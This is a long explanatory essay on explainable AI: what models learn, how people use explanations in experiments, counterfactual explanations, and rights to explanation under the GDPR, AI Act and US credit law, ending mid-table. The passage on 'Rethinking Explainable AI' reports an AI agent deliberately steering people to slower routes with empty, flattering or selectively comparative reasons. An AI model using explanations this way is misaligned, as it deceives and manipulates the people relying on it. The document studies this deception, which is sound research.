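The test may explain part of the failure. A planet's mass has almost no effect on its own orbit, because a heavier planet feels a stronger pull but is also harder to accelerate. The simulations left out the pull of planets on one another, which could have revealed their masses. Lemos and colleagues had the same difficulty, and badly estimated the masses of bodies that barely affect their neighbors. Because the force on a planet is proportional to its mass, the transformer had to predict a quantity its data contained little information about, while the comparison model received the masses directly. But this doesn't explain why distance was missing from three of the laws, since the transformer had the positions.

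A more general test gave a similar result. Vafa and colleagues created 100 small datasets, each with a different simple quantity calculated from the planets' masses, positions and velocities, and trained the transformer to predict each quantity. If the transformer had based what it learned on Newtonian mechanics, it should have made similar predictions for orbits with similar masses, positions and velocities. Instead, it often made different predictions for similar orbits and similar predictions for very different ones.

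Experiments by Vafa and colleagues with the board game Othello suggest why a model can predict accurately without learning the right structure. Networks trained on lists of moves almost always choose a legal next move. The researchers trained such a network further to reconstruct the whole board. It often got the board wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same moves as the real one. The network had kept enough information to find legal moves, which was all its original training required. Similarly, the model that squares the time can predict an uninterrupted fall without representing speed.

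These results count against the hope that accurate models usually share the structure of what they predict. They don't show how often models lack that structure, since the transformer is tiny by current standards and was trained only on orbits. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* and *Rediscovering orbital mechanics* are also hard to compare cleanly, because the first used simulated planets and the second real ones, and their networks had different designs and tasks. Still, the clearest difference is that Lemos and colleagues built forces and masses into their network, while Vafa and colleagues' transformer had to learn them from data.

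*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) examines why the transformer failed, which it describes as still unclear, and studies how built-in assumptions guide what such models learn. Even if the right assumptions are enough, researchers will still have to choose them. Physicists can draw on centuries of successful theory, but a biologist studying a poorly understood disease has much less to go on. A short formula that fits a network may then be only a good guess, and Lemos and colleagues recommend treating their own method's results as candidates for further experiments.

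## What non-experts learn from explanations in experiments

Most people who receive an explanation can't check it the way physicists can check a formula extracted from a network against the motion of the planets, so its value depends on how they interpret it. Since 2018, researchers have tested how thousands of people interpret explanations, and the results are mostly disappointing.

An explanation might help readers predict what the target model will do, which researchers call *simulation* and which is close to Páez's test of understanding. It might also help them notice more of the model's errors or make better decisions when using the model. To measure any of these, researchers have to compare people's answers with correct ones. Asking people whether they understood the explanation or trust the system is much easier, and in many studies researchers do only that.

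A loan officer who learned the surrogate rule "approve if the job is stable" would correctly predict 90% of the decisions in the four-row table and probably feel well informed, but would not know whether the model refuses the right people.

### Readable models and missed mistakes

For *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) recruited 3,800 people for four experiments on estimating apartment prices. Everyone saw the same predictions for the same apartments, produced by a linear formula. Some people could see the formula's coefficients, while others saw only its output. The formula used two facts about each apartment in some versions and eight in others. Only the presentation differed, so it must have caused any differences in behavior.

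In the first experiment, 1,250 people estimated apartment prices on the Upper West Side of New York. Those with a model guessed what it would predict for each apartment, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate. People who could see a formula that used two facts about each apartment were the best at guessing its predictions. But they followed it no more closely than people with an eight-fact formula they couldn't see. On ordinary apartments, they would have done better to follow the two-fact formula more closely, because it was more accurate than they were.

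The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, so the bathrooms contributed over $1 million. People who could see the coefficients stayed closer to this inflated prediction than people who couldn't. Those who saw the coefficients also made worse estimates of the actual price of a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, and people with no model made the best ones. A second experiment, with 750 new people and prices cut to a tenth, gave very similar results.

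The later experiments suggest that the coefficients distracted people, rather than making the formula's number look justified. In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated all the prices before they saw any model, and those who were then shown the formula corrected its mistakes better than people had in the first two experiments. In the fourth, the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared among people who received a note pointing out that an apartment was unusual.

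These results complicate Rudin's case for readable models. The formula was its own perfectly faithful explanation, but people still missed its mistakes. Judges and doctors would have more time and training than people doing a short online task, and the researchers could see that the formula would fail on an apartment with too many bathrooms because they could read it. A readable model makes errors easier to find for someone looking for them, but the experiments give little reason to expect that ordinary users will look.

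People's stated confidence in a formula was also a poor guide to how closely they followed it. In the first experiment, people with the visible two-fact formula were a quarter of a point more confident in its predictions, on a five-point scale, than people with the hidden eight-fact one, but they didn't follow it more closely. In the second experiment, the difference in confidence wasn't significant.

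### Accepting right and wrong advice alike

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) studied people deciding whether to accept a model's answer. The tasks were to judge whether beer and book reviews were positive, and to answer questions from a law school admission test. About 100 people took part in each version of each task, and they earned more for correct answers. The researchers chose models about as accurate as the people, so that each could in principle catch the other's mistakes.

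On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the model 84%. People who saw the model's answer and its confidence did better than either, at 89%. Also highlighting the words that most influenced the model didn't help, and accuracy was 88%. The results were the same on the other tasks.

The average scores combined two opposite effects. Explaining the model's answer made people more accurate when the model was right, but on the beer reviews and the law questions it made them less accurate when the model was wrong. The model got 42 of the 50 beer reviews right and 8 wrong. If an explanation led people to accept 2% more of the right answers and 10.5% more of the wrong ones, they would get 0.84 more reviews right among the 42 and 0.84 fewer right among the 8, so their average score wouldn't change.

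Better explanations didn't solve the problem. For the law questions, one of the researchers wrote short arguments based on a test preparation book, including plausible arguments for wrong answers. These are good explanations in that they make a clear case for an answer, but that clarity makes them dangerous when the answer is wrong.

### Empty reasons and misplaced trust

In 1978 the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues used the word *placebic* for reasons that contain no information, such as "because I have to make copies" when asking to use a copier. Some researchers now use placebic explanations as a control, much as drug trials use sugar pills.

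*Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) compared empty explanations of chess puzzles with explanations that players could act on. Players found the two kinds about equally satisfying, but those with usable explanations scored significantly higher on the puzzles, a difference that a satisfaction survey would have missed. However, empty explanations were not significantly more satisfying than no explanation, so people don't simply like any text they are given. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), by the same researchers, describes similarly mixed results from other studies. In one, empty explanations caused misplaced trust. In another, on content moderation, they made human moderators seem less biased but had no such effect for AI moderators.

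Masters, Gallagher and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explainable AI*, tested whether explanations can be used to deceive. They asked 50 people to choose a route on a map that showed how long each route would take. An AI agent then recommended another route, usually a longer one, and gave essentially meaningless reasons for it. The agents used different styles:

| Style of explanation | How often people switched routes |
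|---|---|
| Long, true and irrelevant remarks about traffic and terrain | Over 43% |
| Comparison with worse routes only | Over 43% |
| General formulas for travel time | 15% |
| Flattery | 18% |

In all, 88% of participants switched at least once, and 78% said afterwards that they would install one of the two most persuasive agents in their car. Nobody had to drive the slower route, and people might resist more if agreeing made their own trip longer. But the map in front of them showed the times, so this deception was unusually easy to detect.

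Explanations don't always increase trust. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) found that rules, charts and prose all raised trust in a tool that searches for good settings. But in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), a study of software agents that act on programmed beliefs and goals, full explanations lowered trust compared with giving no explanation, even though the system was trustworthy. The paper suggests the explanations may have been too long or complex. Explaining why the agent did one thing instead of another led to more trust than a full explanation did, although people didn't consistently prefer it.

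Lower trust can also be a good result. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) tested six kinds of explanation charts on biased loan recommendation models and found that better comprehension went with lower trust. People who understand a biased model should trust it less, so a study that measured success by trust would rank the clearest charts lowest.

### How much help was available

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) cites an analysis of 370 studies of AI-assisted decisions, about half of which gave people explanations. Overall, the explanations did not significantly improve decisions. This could mean that the explanations were poor, that people used them badly, or that the explanations could not have added anything to what people already knew.

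To separate these possibilities, Guo and colleagues calculate how well an ideal decision-maker could do with different information. Suppose that success means giving the right answer. Let $R_\varnothing$ be the accuracy of an ideal decision-maker who knows only how common each answer is, $R_X$ the accuracy of one who also sees all the facts of a case, and $R_H$ the accuracy of one who sees only what people answered without an explanation. (The ideal decision-maker knows how all these things relate to the truth.) Then

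$$\text{total value of the facts} = R_X - R_\varnothing, \qquad \text{value people have not yet used} = R_X - R_H$$

The actual effect of an explanation is the difference in people's performance with and without it. Guo and colleagues compare this effect with the two limits.

An explanation computed from the facts and the model's prediction provably can't help an ideal decision-maker who already has both, because it contains no new information. It can only help people who aren't making full use of the facts and the prediction.

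Suppose people predict the decisions of the lender in the four-row table from an applicant's job and recent moves. The lender approves half of the applicants, so $R_\varnothing = 0.5$, and the two facts determine the decision, so $R_X = 1$. If people already guess that the lender approves everyone with a stable job, $R_H = 0.9$ and they can gain at most 0.1. An explanation that highlights the job adds nothing, although the job is the better single predictor. An explanation that draws attention to recent moves could add the full 0.1.

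Guo and colleagues used this approach to reanalyze Bansal and colleagues' review experiments and an earlier study in which people tried to spot deceptive hotel reviews. People are bad at spotting deception, and their unaided answers captured only about a fifth of the value of the facts. Highlighting influential words raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points, and showing similar reviews raised it by 8. People are already good at telling whether a review is positive, and most explanations contained almost no useful information that their own answers lacked. The effects on accuracy in that task ranged from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 1.

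This is a convincing account of why the two tasks differed, though explaining known results is easier than predicting new ones. The account also doesn't explain why people in Bansal and colleagues' experiments accepted more wrong answers. Highlighting random words in the hotel reviews raised accuracy by 7 points, with a margin of error that overlaps the one for real highlights. Much of the benefit of real highlights may therefore have come from something other than which words were highlighted, such as people reading more carefully.

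### Turning charts into prose

Many people find the standard charts hard to read. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), which asked experts what explanations should provide under the EU's data protection law, participants described SHAP charts as "uninformative" or "too difficult for me", and two thought the charts could mislead. *ContextualSHAP* (2025) presents a tool that addresses this difficulty by having a language model describe the chart, and reports encouraging but preliminary reactions from users in a healthcare example.

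In a larger trial, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026, *Can AI Help Explain AI?*) showed 128 people seven explanation charts, including LIME and SHAP charts, once with a description by GPT-5.6 Sol and once without. On a five-point scale, the descriptions raised agreement with "I understand how the model works" from 3.61 to 3.96 and reported trust in the model's prediction by 0.26. People with the least experience of such charts gained the most.

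Nobody checked whether participants could answer questions about the models or spot wrong predictions, so the trial shows only that they felt better informed. The rise in trust is also hard to interpret. The researchers had told GPT-5.6 Sol to explain how each chart helps users and to include any relevant improvements in accuracy, so one description reported very good test results that people who saw only the chart did not receive. Such results are a sensible reason to trust a model, but they don't explain its prediction.

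*Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues, 2026), a study of fake product reviews, shows more clearly how a readable explanation can fail to reflect how the model works. The researchers first interviewed ten people about how they spot fake reviews. They then gave ChatGPT a prompt based on the cues these people mentioned, such as contradictions and vague praise, and had it classify reviews and explain its answers. The prompt deliberately didn't try to reproduce the classifier's internal logic. The comparison explanations highlighted the words that had most influenced a different classifier's decision.

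The researchers showed 166 people both the written explanations and the highlighted words for six reviews. On a scale from −2 to 2, where positive scores mean a preference for the written explanations, satisfaction averaged 1.33, understandability 1.31 and trust 1.22. Participants often found the highlights confusing or arbitrary. This was a reasonable reaction, because real and fake reviews use much the same words, so highlighting a word like "great" doesn't tell a reader much.

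The questions about understandability included whether an explanation made the AI's decision-making more transparent. People favored the written explanations on this measure, even though the researchers had designed them to match how people think about reviews. Satisfaction and understandability had a correlation of 0.99, so the ratings may reflect a single overall impression. ChatGPT had also classified all six reviews correctly, so the study couldn't test whether the explanations would have persuaded people of a wrong answer.

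According to one explanation, a review was fake partly because its writer described the product as both a Christmas gift for a daughter and a birthday gift for a son. But a parent could easily have bought it twice. Readers can still judge this argument against the review, so it may help them decide whether the review is fake even if they learn nothing reliable about the classifier from it.

Experiments that use language models in place of human readers suggest what a harder test might find. In *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026), two language models wrote descriptions of SHAP values for forecasts of a household's electricity use. The same models then judged the forecasts with and without these descriptions. The descriptions didn't significantly improve the models' accuracy on four tasks, such as estimating the size of the forecast's error. Descriptions of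 the wrong forecast raised the models' confidence about as much as correct ones did, though both increases were small.

In the fifth task, the researchers made the forecasts unreliable by altering the input data so that, for instance, recent consumption looked far too low for winter. The two models identified the forecasts as unreliable 30% of the time without a description and 15% of the time with one. The descriptions correctly reported the SHAP values but made the strange inputs sound normal. One of the models, GPT-4o, is now old, and people may react differently, so the same test is worth running on people.

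### Professionals reviewing cases

People who review cases for a living might use explanations better than online volunteers. For *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 people, including professional fraud analysts. Some cases were real financial transactions, and others came from public datasets on topics such as credit and maternal health. The reviewers saw a model's risk score alone or with one of eight versions of Shapley values.

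No version of the explanations reliably made decisions more accurate or sped up the slowest ones. Several made reviewers more confident. Conditional Shapley values, for example, raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by 58%. With only 37 reviewers, the study could have missed a small gain in accuracy, but the results don't suggest a gain large enough to justify this much extra confidence.

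Standard technical scores for explanations didn't predict what reviewers thought of them either. One common score measures faithfulness by removing the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and checking how quickly the model becomes uncertain. Explanations that did well on this test weren't clearer to reviewers. Explanations focused on a few inputs were associated with lower confidence among reviewers, although researchers tend to assume that people prefer them. A developer who improves an explainer's technical scores therefore can't assume that its users will benefit.

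Truss and colleagues cite more encouraging experiments by Senoner and colleagues, in which factory inspectors saw heatmaps marking the part of a circuit board that a model had flagged as abnormal. The heatmaps raised inspectors' balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on good and defective boards) from 88.6% to 96.3% without slowing them down. The inspectors could look at the marked spot and see whether a component was missing. A fraud analyst who learns that the time of a transaction added 0.2 to its risk score has no similar way to check the explanation.

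### How readers fill the gaps

Every simplified explanation leaves something out, and readers may fill the gap themselves. Our refused applicant had a SHAP value of −0.45 for the recent move and −0.05 for the stable job. The lender approves half of the applicants who have just moved, but its rule is so strange that few people would guess it from these two values. They would more naturally conclude that the lender distrusts people who have just moved.

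*Explainability pitfalls* (Ehsan and Riedl, 2024) describes an experiment in which people readily found meaning in numbers they couldn't understand. Participants imagined they were stranded space explorers and watched videos of robots fetching their supplies. All the robots took the same actions, but one "explained" itself by displaying unlabeled numbers. These were its estimates of how good each possible action was, with no reason why one was better than another.

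People with and without a background in AI both mistook the robot's numbers for a sign of intelligence, but for different reasons. Those with a background in AI associated mathematics with logical thinking and expected to be able to use the numbers later. The others thought the robot seemed clever because they couldn't understand the numbers.

The mistaken beliefs people form from explanations can last. Truss and colleagues cite research in which an AI gave people correct advice with incorrect explanations. People inferred faulty ways of reasoning from the explanations and kept reasoning that way when they no longer had the AI.

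There is less direct evidence that people invent stories about a model than that they misplace their trust in it, because most studies record ratings and decisions without asking people what they think the model is doing. The apartment experiments also suggest a different problem. People who saw the full formula didn't have to guess how the model worked, but they still overlooked the extra bathrooms. More detail may therefore reduce guesswork but make important facts harder to spot.

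### Designs that worked better

The more successful designs mostly directed people to something they could check, as the inspectors' heatmaps and the note about unusual apartments did. Asking people for their own estimate before they see the model's prediction also seems to help, because it makes them look at the case first.

Other designs made people less likely to follow bad advice. Bansal and colleagues tried an *adaptive* explanation, which gave reasons for the model's answer when the model was confident and for its top two answers when it was less confident. People agreed with the model less often on the uncertain cases, but their overall accuracy didn't improve significantly. One reason may be that they still had to catch the mistakes the model was confident about.

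Masters and colleagues also tested an agent that recommended a bad route but listed the options in a plain table ranked by speed. It changed people's minds only 10.7% of the time. The agent that compared its route only with worse ones was about four times as persuasive. Comparisons are a natural way to explain a choice, but whoever picks the alternatives has a lot of influence. Masters and colleagues therefore recommend helping users make their own comparisons.

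Letting people ask questions is promising for the same reason. Afroogh and colleagues cite Hoffman's review of 34 explanation systems, which concluded that interactive ones best helped users make sense of an AI system but were the least common. Ehsan and Riedl suggest prompting people with "what if" questions so that they think about an explanation before accepting it. But Truss and colleagues point out that interactive systems rely on people knowing what to ask. Our refused applicant would get the loan with a *less* stable job, but few people would think to ask about that.

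## What a person affected by a decision is owed

An applicant who doesn't know which questions to ask depends on what the lender volunteers or the law makes it disclose. How much the applicant should be told depends on whether they want to know why the lender refused, contest the refusal, or get a different result next time.

Our applicant has a stable job and has recently moved. The lender refused them because these two facts occurred together. The applicant can object that the lender would have approved them with an *unstable* job, which makes no sense as a lending policy. To get a different result, they should keep the job and wait until the move no longer counts as recent.

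### Finding the nearest successful applicant

An explainer can find a counterfactual explanation (a change in the input that would have changed the output) as follows:

1. Take the applicant's input $x$ and the wanted outcome $y'$, here approval.
2. Choose a distance $d$ that measures how far any other input is from $x$.
3. Search for inputs to which the target model $h$ gives the outcome $y'$.
4. Report how the nearest of these inputs differs from $x$.

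In symbols, the explainer looks for

$$x^* = \underset{x'}{\arg\min}\; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad h(x') = y'$$

Many models output a score instead of a yes or no. Sandra Wachter and colleagues, who brought these explanations into the debate about automated decisions, therefore minimize a sum:

$$\lambda\,\big(h(x') - y'\big)^2 + d(x, x')$$

The first term penalizes distance from the target score $y'$, and the second penalizes large changes. The explainer raises $\lambda$ until the score is close enough to $y'$.

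Our applicant differs from only three other possible applicants. Changing both facts still leads to refusal, so the search discards that option. Two single changes remain, and the choice of distance decides between them:

| How the explainer measures distance | No recent move | Unstable job | Nearest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of facts changed | 1 | 1 | Tie |
| Each change divided by the standard deviation of that fact | 3.3 | 2 | Unstable job |
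| Rarity of the resulting applicant (1 divided by their share) | 2.2 | 20 | No recent move |

Dividing by the standard deviation is a common way to put dollars and years on the same scale. A yes/no fact that is true of a share $p$ of people has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 0.5 for the job and 0.3 for the move. Few people have moved recently, so a change in that fact counts as larger than a change in the job. The explanation given to our applicant would therefore be that they would have got the loan with an unstable job, which is true but useless as advice.

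The same problem arises with less strange rules. Suppose another lender approves anyone whose income minus twice their debt is at least $20,000. Someone who earns $30,000 and owes $10,000 falls $10,000 short. If the distance adds up the changes in dollars, the nearest way to be approved is to owe $5,000 less. If it adds up the squares of the changes, the nearest way is to earn $2,000 more and owe $4,000 less. If it divides each change by a typical spread before adding them, say $20,000 for incomes and $4,000 for debts, the nearest way is to earn $10,000 more. All three statements are true of the model, but they suggest different plans.

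Páez objects that there is no principled way to choose the distance. That seems right if the only aim is to describe the model. For someone who wants advice, the distance should reflect how much of a burden each change would be to them, but the lender usually doesn't know that. Time alone would be a poor measure of the burden, since our applicant could quit their job tomorrow but might have to wait months for the move to stop counting against them.

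### Changes that are impossible or unwise

A person may be unable to make a change that would reverse the model's output. Our applicant can't undo the move, and nobody can become five years younger. Other changes are possible but harmful. If our applicant quit their job and reapplied at once, the lender would approve the loan, but they would find it harder to repay. If they quit and reapplied a year later, the move would no longer count as recent, and the lender would refuse them for having an unstable job.

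Developers can stop the explainer from suggesting some changes, such as a different age or a worse job. This makes sense for advice but, as Sullivan's example of race showed, it can hide discrimination from someone who wants to contest a decision. Our applicant's best evidence that something is wrong with the lender's rule is that an unstable job would have helped. Excluding every impractical change would hide this evidence, so the explainer should search separately for advice and for grounds for complaint.

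Running the target model on the changed input confirms a counterfactual only for the current model. If the lender retrains it while our applicant waits, the advice may no longer work. Páez also cites research in which people manipulated counterfactual methods so that tiny changes in the input produced drastically different explanations.

### Reasons without brain scans

Perhaps all this demands more of machines than anyone demands of people. Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, imagines a town council that bans tall buildings. Residents would learn more from a statement that the council wants to protect local recreational facilities and believes the ban is necessary for this than from scans of the councillors' brains taken in the days before the vote.

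Zerilli argues that explanations of this kind are often enough for judging an automated decision too. He draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who pointed out that the easiest way to predict a chess computer's moves is to treat it as a player who knows the rules and wants to win. This works whether or not the computer has beliefs and desires. If people accept such explanations from a parole board, Zerilli sees no general reason to demand a different kind from a neural network that does the same job, especially since brains are also too complicated to follow in detail.

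According to Zerilli, an adequate explanation must be brief enough for the person to understand, and it must let them predict what the system will do. Prediction matters because a reason explains a past decision only if it actually influenced it, and in that case anyone who knows the reason should be able to predict the same result from the same facts. Suppose a network rates prisoners as high-risk if their offense scores above 8 for seriousness and they are over 21. Someone who knows this can predict that an 18-year-old whose offense scores 7 will get a low rating. And a prisoner who learned that the network associated their Hispanic heritage with crime could challenge the rating in court without knowing the network's weights.

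Zerilli accepts that some reasons need a deeper explanation. A medical model might associate asthma with recovery from pneumonia, which is baffling until someone realizes that hospitals treat asthma patients more aggressively. The lender's preference for movers with unstable jobs is baffling in the same way. Our applicant could report the preference, but someone would have to study the lender's data to tell whether it reflected a real pattern or an error.

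This is a good defense of leaving things out, but Zerilli's standard of accuracy is too low for explanations given to an individual. It requires predictions significantly better than chance and no worse than those people can make from human decision-makers' stated reasons, though Zerilli concedes that the accuracy of human reasons may be impossible to measure. For example, "The lender wants borrowers with stable jobs" is brief and predicts 90% of the lender's decisions, when guessing would get 50%, but it is wrong about our applicant. A reason given to a person has to be right about that person's case and about any alternatives it mentions, however well it predicts other people's results.

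### Whether a stated reason binds anyone

In an earlier paper, *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli and colleagues argue that critics hold algorithms to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent people are. Part of the evidence is that people often invent reasons for what they did. In one experiment, some participants explained why they had chosen a face they had actually rejected.

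In *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, Peters (2022) replies that people who give a reason also commit themselves to it. Suppose a recruiter says she rejected a candidate for lack of experience, then hires someone with even less. Her colleagues will criticize her for being inconsistent, rather than conclude that experience matters to her only sometimes. People expect such criticism, so they tend to bring their later decisions into line with their stated reasons. A reason that was false when the recruiter gave it can therefore become true of her later decisions.

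Follow-up experiments support this. When participants later saw the same pairs of faces, they tended to choose the face they had defended, not the one they had originally preferred. In another study, Strandberg and colleagues misled people about their own ratings of a political statement. Many accepted the false rating as their own, and the change in attitude persisted a week later, especially among people who had given reasons for it.

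An explainer has no such effect on the target model. If it attributes a risk score to age when the model used ethnicity, the model will go on using ethnicity until a programmer notices and corrects it. Developers could force the model to follow the explainer's simple reasons, but Peters points out that this would probably sacrifice the accuracy that led them to choose a complicated model.

Peters claims only that human decisions are sometimes more transparent, and knows of no study that compares how well the two kinds of explanation predict later decisions. The experiments also concern faces and political opinions, where people lose nothing by changing their minds. A loan officer under pressure to meet a target might be less consistent. And if a reason only becomes true later, the person who first received it was still given a false reason.

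The reply does identify something applicants need, though, which is for the lender to stand by its reasons. Someone who waits a year because the lender mentioned their move is relying on that. Software can't make this commitment, but the lender can, by checking new decisions against the reasons it has given and correcting the model when they don't match. Peters sets aside such combinations of people and algorithms, but the law covers them, since it places the duty to explain on the organization that uses the model.

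### A credit score under the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that software makes without human involvement and that significantly affect someone. Where it allows such decisions on the basis of a contract or consent, the person may demand human intervention, express their point of view and contest the result. Article 15(1)(h) also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The leading case on this phrase is the EU Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22.

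A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a woman a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet sent her a score and told her it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". This didn't explain the refusal, since the information she received suggested that her credit was very good. Dun & Bradstreet claimed trade secrecy protected everything else.

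The rules can apply to the score even though the operator made the final decision. According to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the Court held in 2023 that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it.

The Court ruled that the woman had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must let her understand which of her data the company used and contest the decision. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step isn't enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The company must explain the decision even if the calculation is complex. If it believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to the regulator or a court, which decides how much she may see. Austria's general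 rule against access to trade secrets was therefore incompatible with the GDPR.

The explanation has to be both simple and true of the model. According to Beisbart and Räz's dilemma, this may be impossible for a large network. The Court mentioned one way to do it, which is to tell the applicant how far different personal data would have led to a different result. A national court could find that sufficient. Such a counterfactual explanation can be both short and exact.

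Páez suggests that simple surrogates could help companies meet the GDPR's duty to provide such information. They could, but high fidelity alone would not be enough. The surrogate that used an applicant's district would match every decision made by the lender that used only income, yet it would describe a principle that the lender never applied. A surrogate with 90% fidelity might be acceptable if it used the right data and was correct about this applicant. The judgment sets no percentage, and an average over other applicants would be the wrong measure. Before sending an explanation, the company should run the target model on the applicant's data, and again with each change that the explanation mentions.

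Our lender could write, "We considered your job and your recent move. Without the move, we would have approved you." Both sentences are true, but they leave out that an unstable job would also have led to approval. The Court did not specify how many variations a company must disclose, but it said the main purpose of the right is to let people contest decisions, which is a good argument for disclosing the one about the job too.

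### When a person decides with the help of AI

The GDPR right applies to decisions based solely on automated processing. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions that an organization bases on the output of a high-risk system, such as one used for credit assessment, even if an employee makes the final choice. Anyone significantly harmed by such a decision can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The article applies only where EU law doesn't already provide this right, so it matters most when the GDPR right doesn't apply.

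It is less clear when people will be able to use this right. The Act's general date of application was 2 August 2026, according to European Parliament Research's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). The amendment that the European Union signed in July 2026 did not change Article 86, so formally the right already applies. But the amendment postponed until 2 December 2027 the rules that classify credit assessment and similar uses as high-risk, partly because technical standards were late. It also exempts systems in use before that date unless their design changes significantly afterwards, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Read literally, the amendment leaves our applicant little to enforce against a private lender before December 2027, and possibly nothing after that if the lender keeps its old model.

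A surrogate could provide at most half of what Article 86 requires. It might identify the main factors behind a score, if it passed the same checks as under the GDPR. It can't describe the role of the score in the decision, because that depends on how the loan officer used it. The officer may have followed every score or overruled half of them. If the officer relied on a misleading SHAP chart, the chart was an element of the decision, and an honest explanation would have to mention it even though it misrepresented the model.

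### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

US lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, whether a person or a program made the decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a refused applicant can obtain a statement of the specific principal reasons. "You didn't reach the qualifying score" is not specific enough. The regulation's official commentary adds that the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender considered. The lender can't omit a principal reason just because the applicant may not see how it relates to repaying a loan. But it doesn't have to say how a factor counted, so it may write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short.

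For lenders that use credit scores, the commentary accepts several ways to select the reasons. One is to compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for all applicants, and to list the factors on which the applicant falls furthest below. If a scorecard simply adds up points $s_i(x_i)$ for each factor, this difference is exactly the factor's interventional Shapley value:

$$\phi_i = s_i(x_i) - \mathbb{E}[s_i]$$

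SHAP can mislead when features interact, even though it can look like a natural extension of an approved method to more complicated models. Our applicant's move had a much larger SHAP value than their job, so a lender that reported only the largest factor would write "length of residence", although the job could just as reasonably be called a principal reason.

In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, said that lenders can't use an algorithm's complexity as an excuse for not giving specific reasons. It also warned that post hoc explanations are approximations whose accuracy lenders must be able to validate. A circular is only guidance, and the Bureau can withdraw it, but lenders would still have to give specific and accurate reasons because the act and the regulation require them.

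A surrogate's output could meet this duty if it listed the factors that mattered most in the target model's decision about this applicant. As under the GDPR, it isn't enough for the surrogate to match the model's decisions. But because the lender needn't say how each factor counted, even an accurate notice may not help much. If our applicant received one that listed "length of residence" and "employment", they could check the lender's records for mistakes. They would also probably conclude that their job wasn't stable enough.

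## What policymakers and the public need explained

Accurate notices to every refused applicant would not show whether the lender should be using its model at all. Regulators, legislators and voters have to decide that, and they need to know how the system treats everyone. Officials also use explained models as evidence about which policy to adopt. If a model predicts a problem well and an explainer identifies the facts the model relies on, officials may assume that changing those facts will solve the problem.

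### Predicting dropout and preventing it

Suppose a school district has 1,000 students. Two hundred of them work night shifts to support their families, and half of these drop out because they need a full-time wage. Only 5% of the other students drop out. Night work also makes students miss school, but missing school does not itself affect whether they drop out.

| | Students | Often absent | Drop out |
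|---|---|---|---|
| Work nights | 200 | 160 | 100 |
| Don't work nights | 800 | 40 | 40 |

The district's records include absences but not jobs. Of the 200 students who are often absent, 82 (41%) drop out, which is half of the 160 night workers and 5% of the other 40. Of the remaining 800 students, 58 (about 7%) drop out. A model trained on the records will therefore rely heavily on absences, and a faithful explainer will show this.

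The district might respond by hiring attendance officers to bring every student to school. Absences would disappear, but 140 students would still drop out. A grant that let the night workers give up their jobs would cut the number to 50, if they then dropped out at the same rate as everyone else.

*Why and How Should We Explain AI?* (Buijsman, 2023) describes the philosopher James Woodward's test for causes. One thing causes another if an intervention on the first changes the second. The intervention must override whatever normally controls the first and affect the second only through the first. The attendance officers meet both conditions, and the number of dropouts stays the same, so absences don't cause students to drop out. If the officers also handed out money, a fall in dropouts would not be evidence that absences mattered.

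The model is still useful for deciding whom to help. Offering the grant to the 200 students who are often absent would reach 160 of the night workers and cut dropouts to 68. But the idea of a grant has to come from knowledge of the students' lives, because Oh and Jin argued that a reliable model and a faithful explanation can't by themselves justify a claim about how the world works.

Causal machine learning is better suited to choosing a policy because it estimates how much an action would change an outcome. *Transparency challenges in policy evaluation with causal machine learning* (Rehill and Biddle, 2024) reports that such tools are starting to be used in real policy evaluations. The district would need data on students who had received grants and on similar students who had not.

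### Someone has to choose the goal

Developers have to specify exactly what a model should aim for. This may expose trade-offs that a policy had left implicit, as Coyle and Weller (2020) point out in *"Explaining" machine learning reveals policy challenges*. Coyle gives an example in a Brookings Institution essay, *The tensions between explainable AI and good public policy*. A government can set up emergency loans for businesses without deciding whether the aim is to save jobs or to get the money back. To automate the loans, someone has to choose one aim or give each a weight.

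Someone also has to decide how bad each kind of error is. *Machine learning and the myth of neutral decision making* (Manley, 2020) describes a tool that the police in Durham, England, developed with the University of Cambridge. Its designers treated releasing someone who then commits a violent crime as worse than detaining someone who would not have reoffended. The tool therefore makes about twice as many cautious errors as dangerous ones.

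The school district faces a similar choice. Suppose that failing to help a future dropout is $w$ times as bad as making an unneeded offer. The district then does the least expected harm by helping every student whose risk of dropping out, $p$, satisfies

$$wp > 1 - p, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad p > \frac{1}{1+w}$$

The model gives students who are often absent a risk of 41% and everyone else a risk of 7.25%. The weight determines who gets help:

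| Weight $w$ | Risk needed for an offer | Students who get an offer |
|---|---|---|
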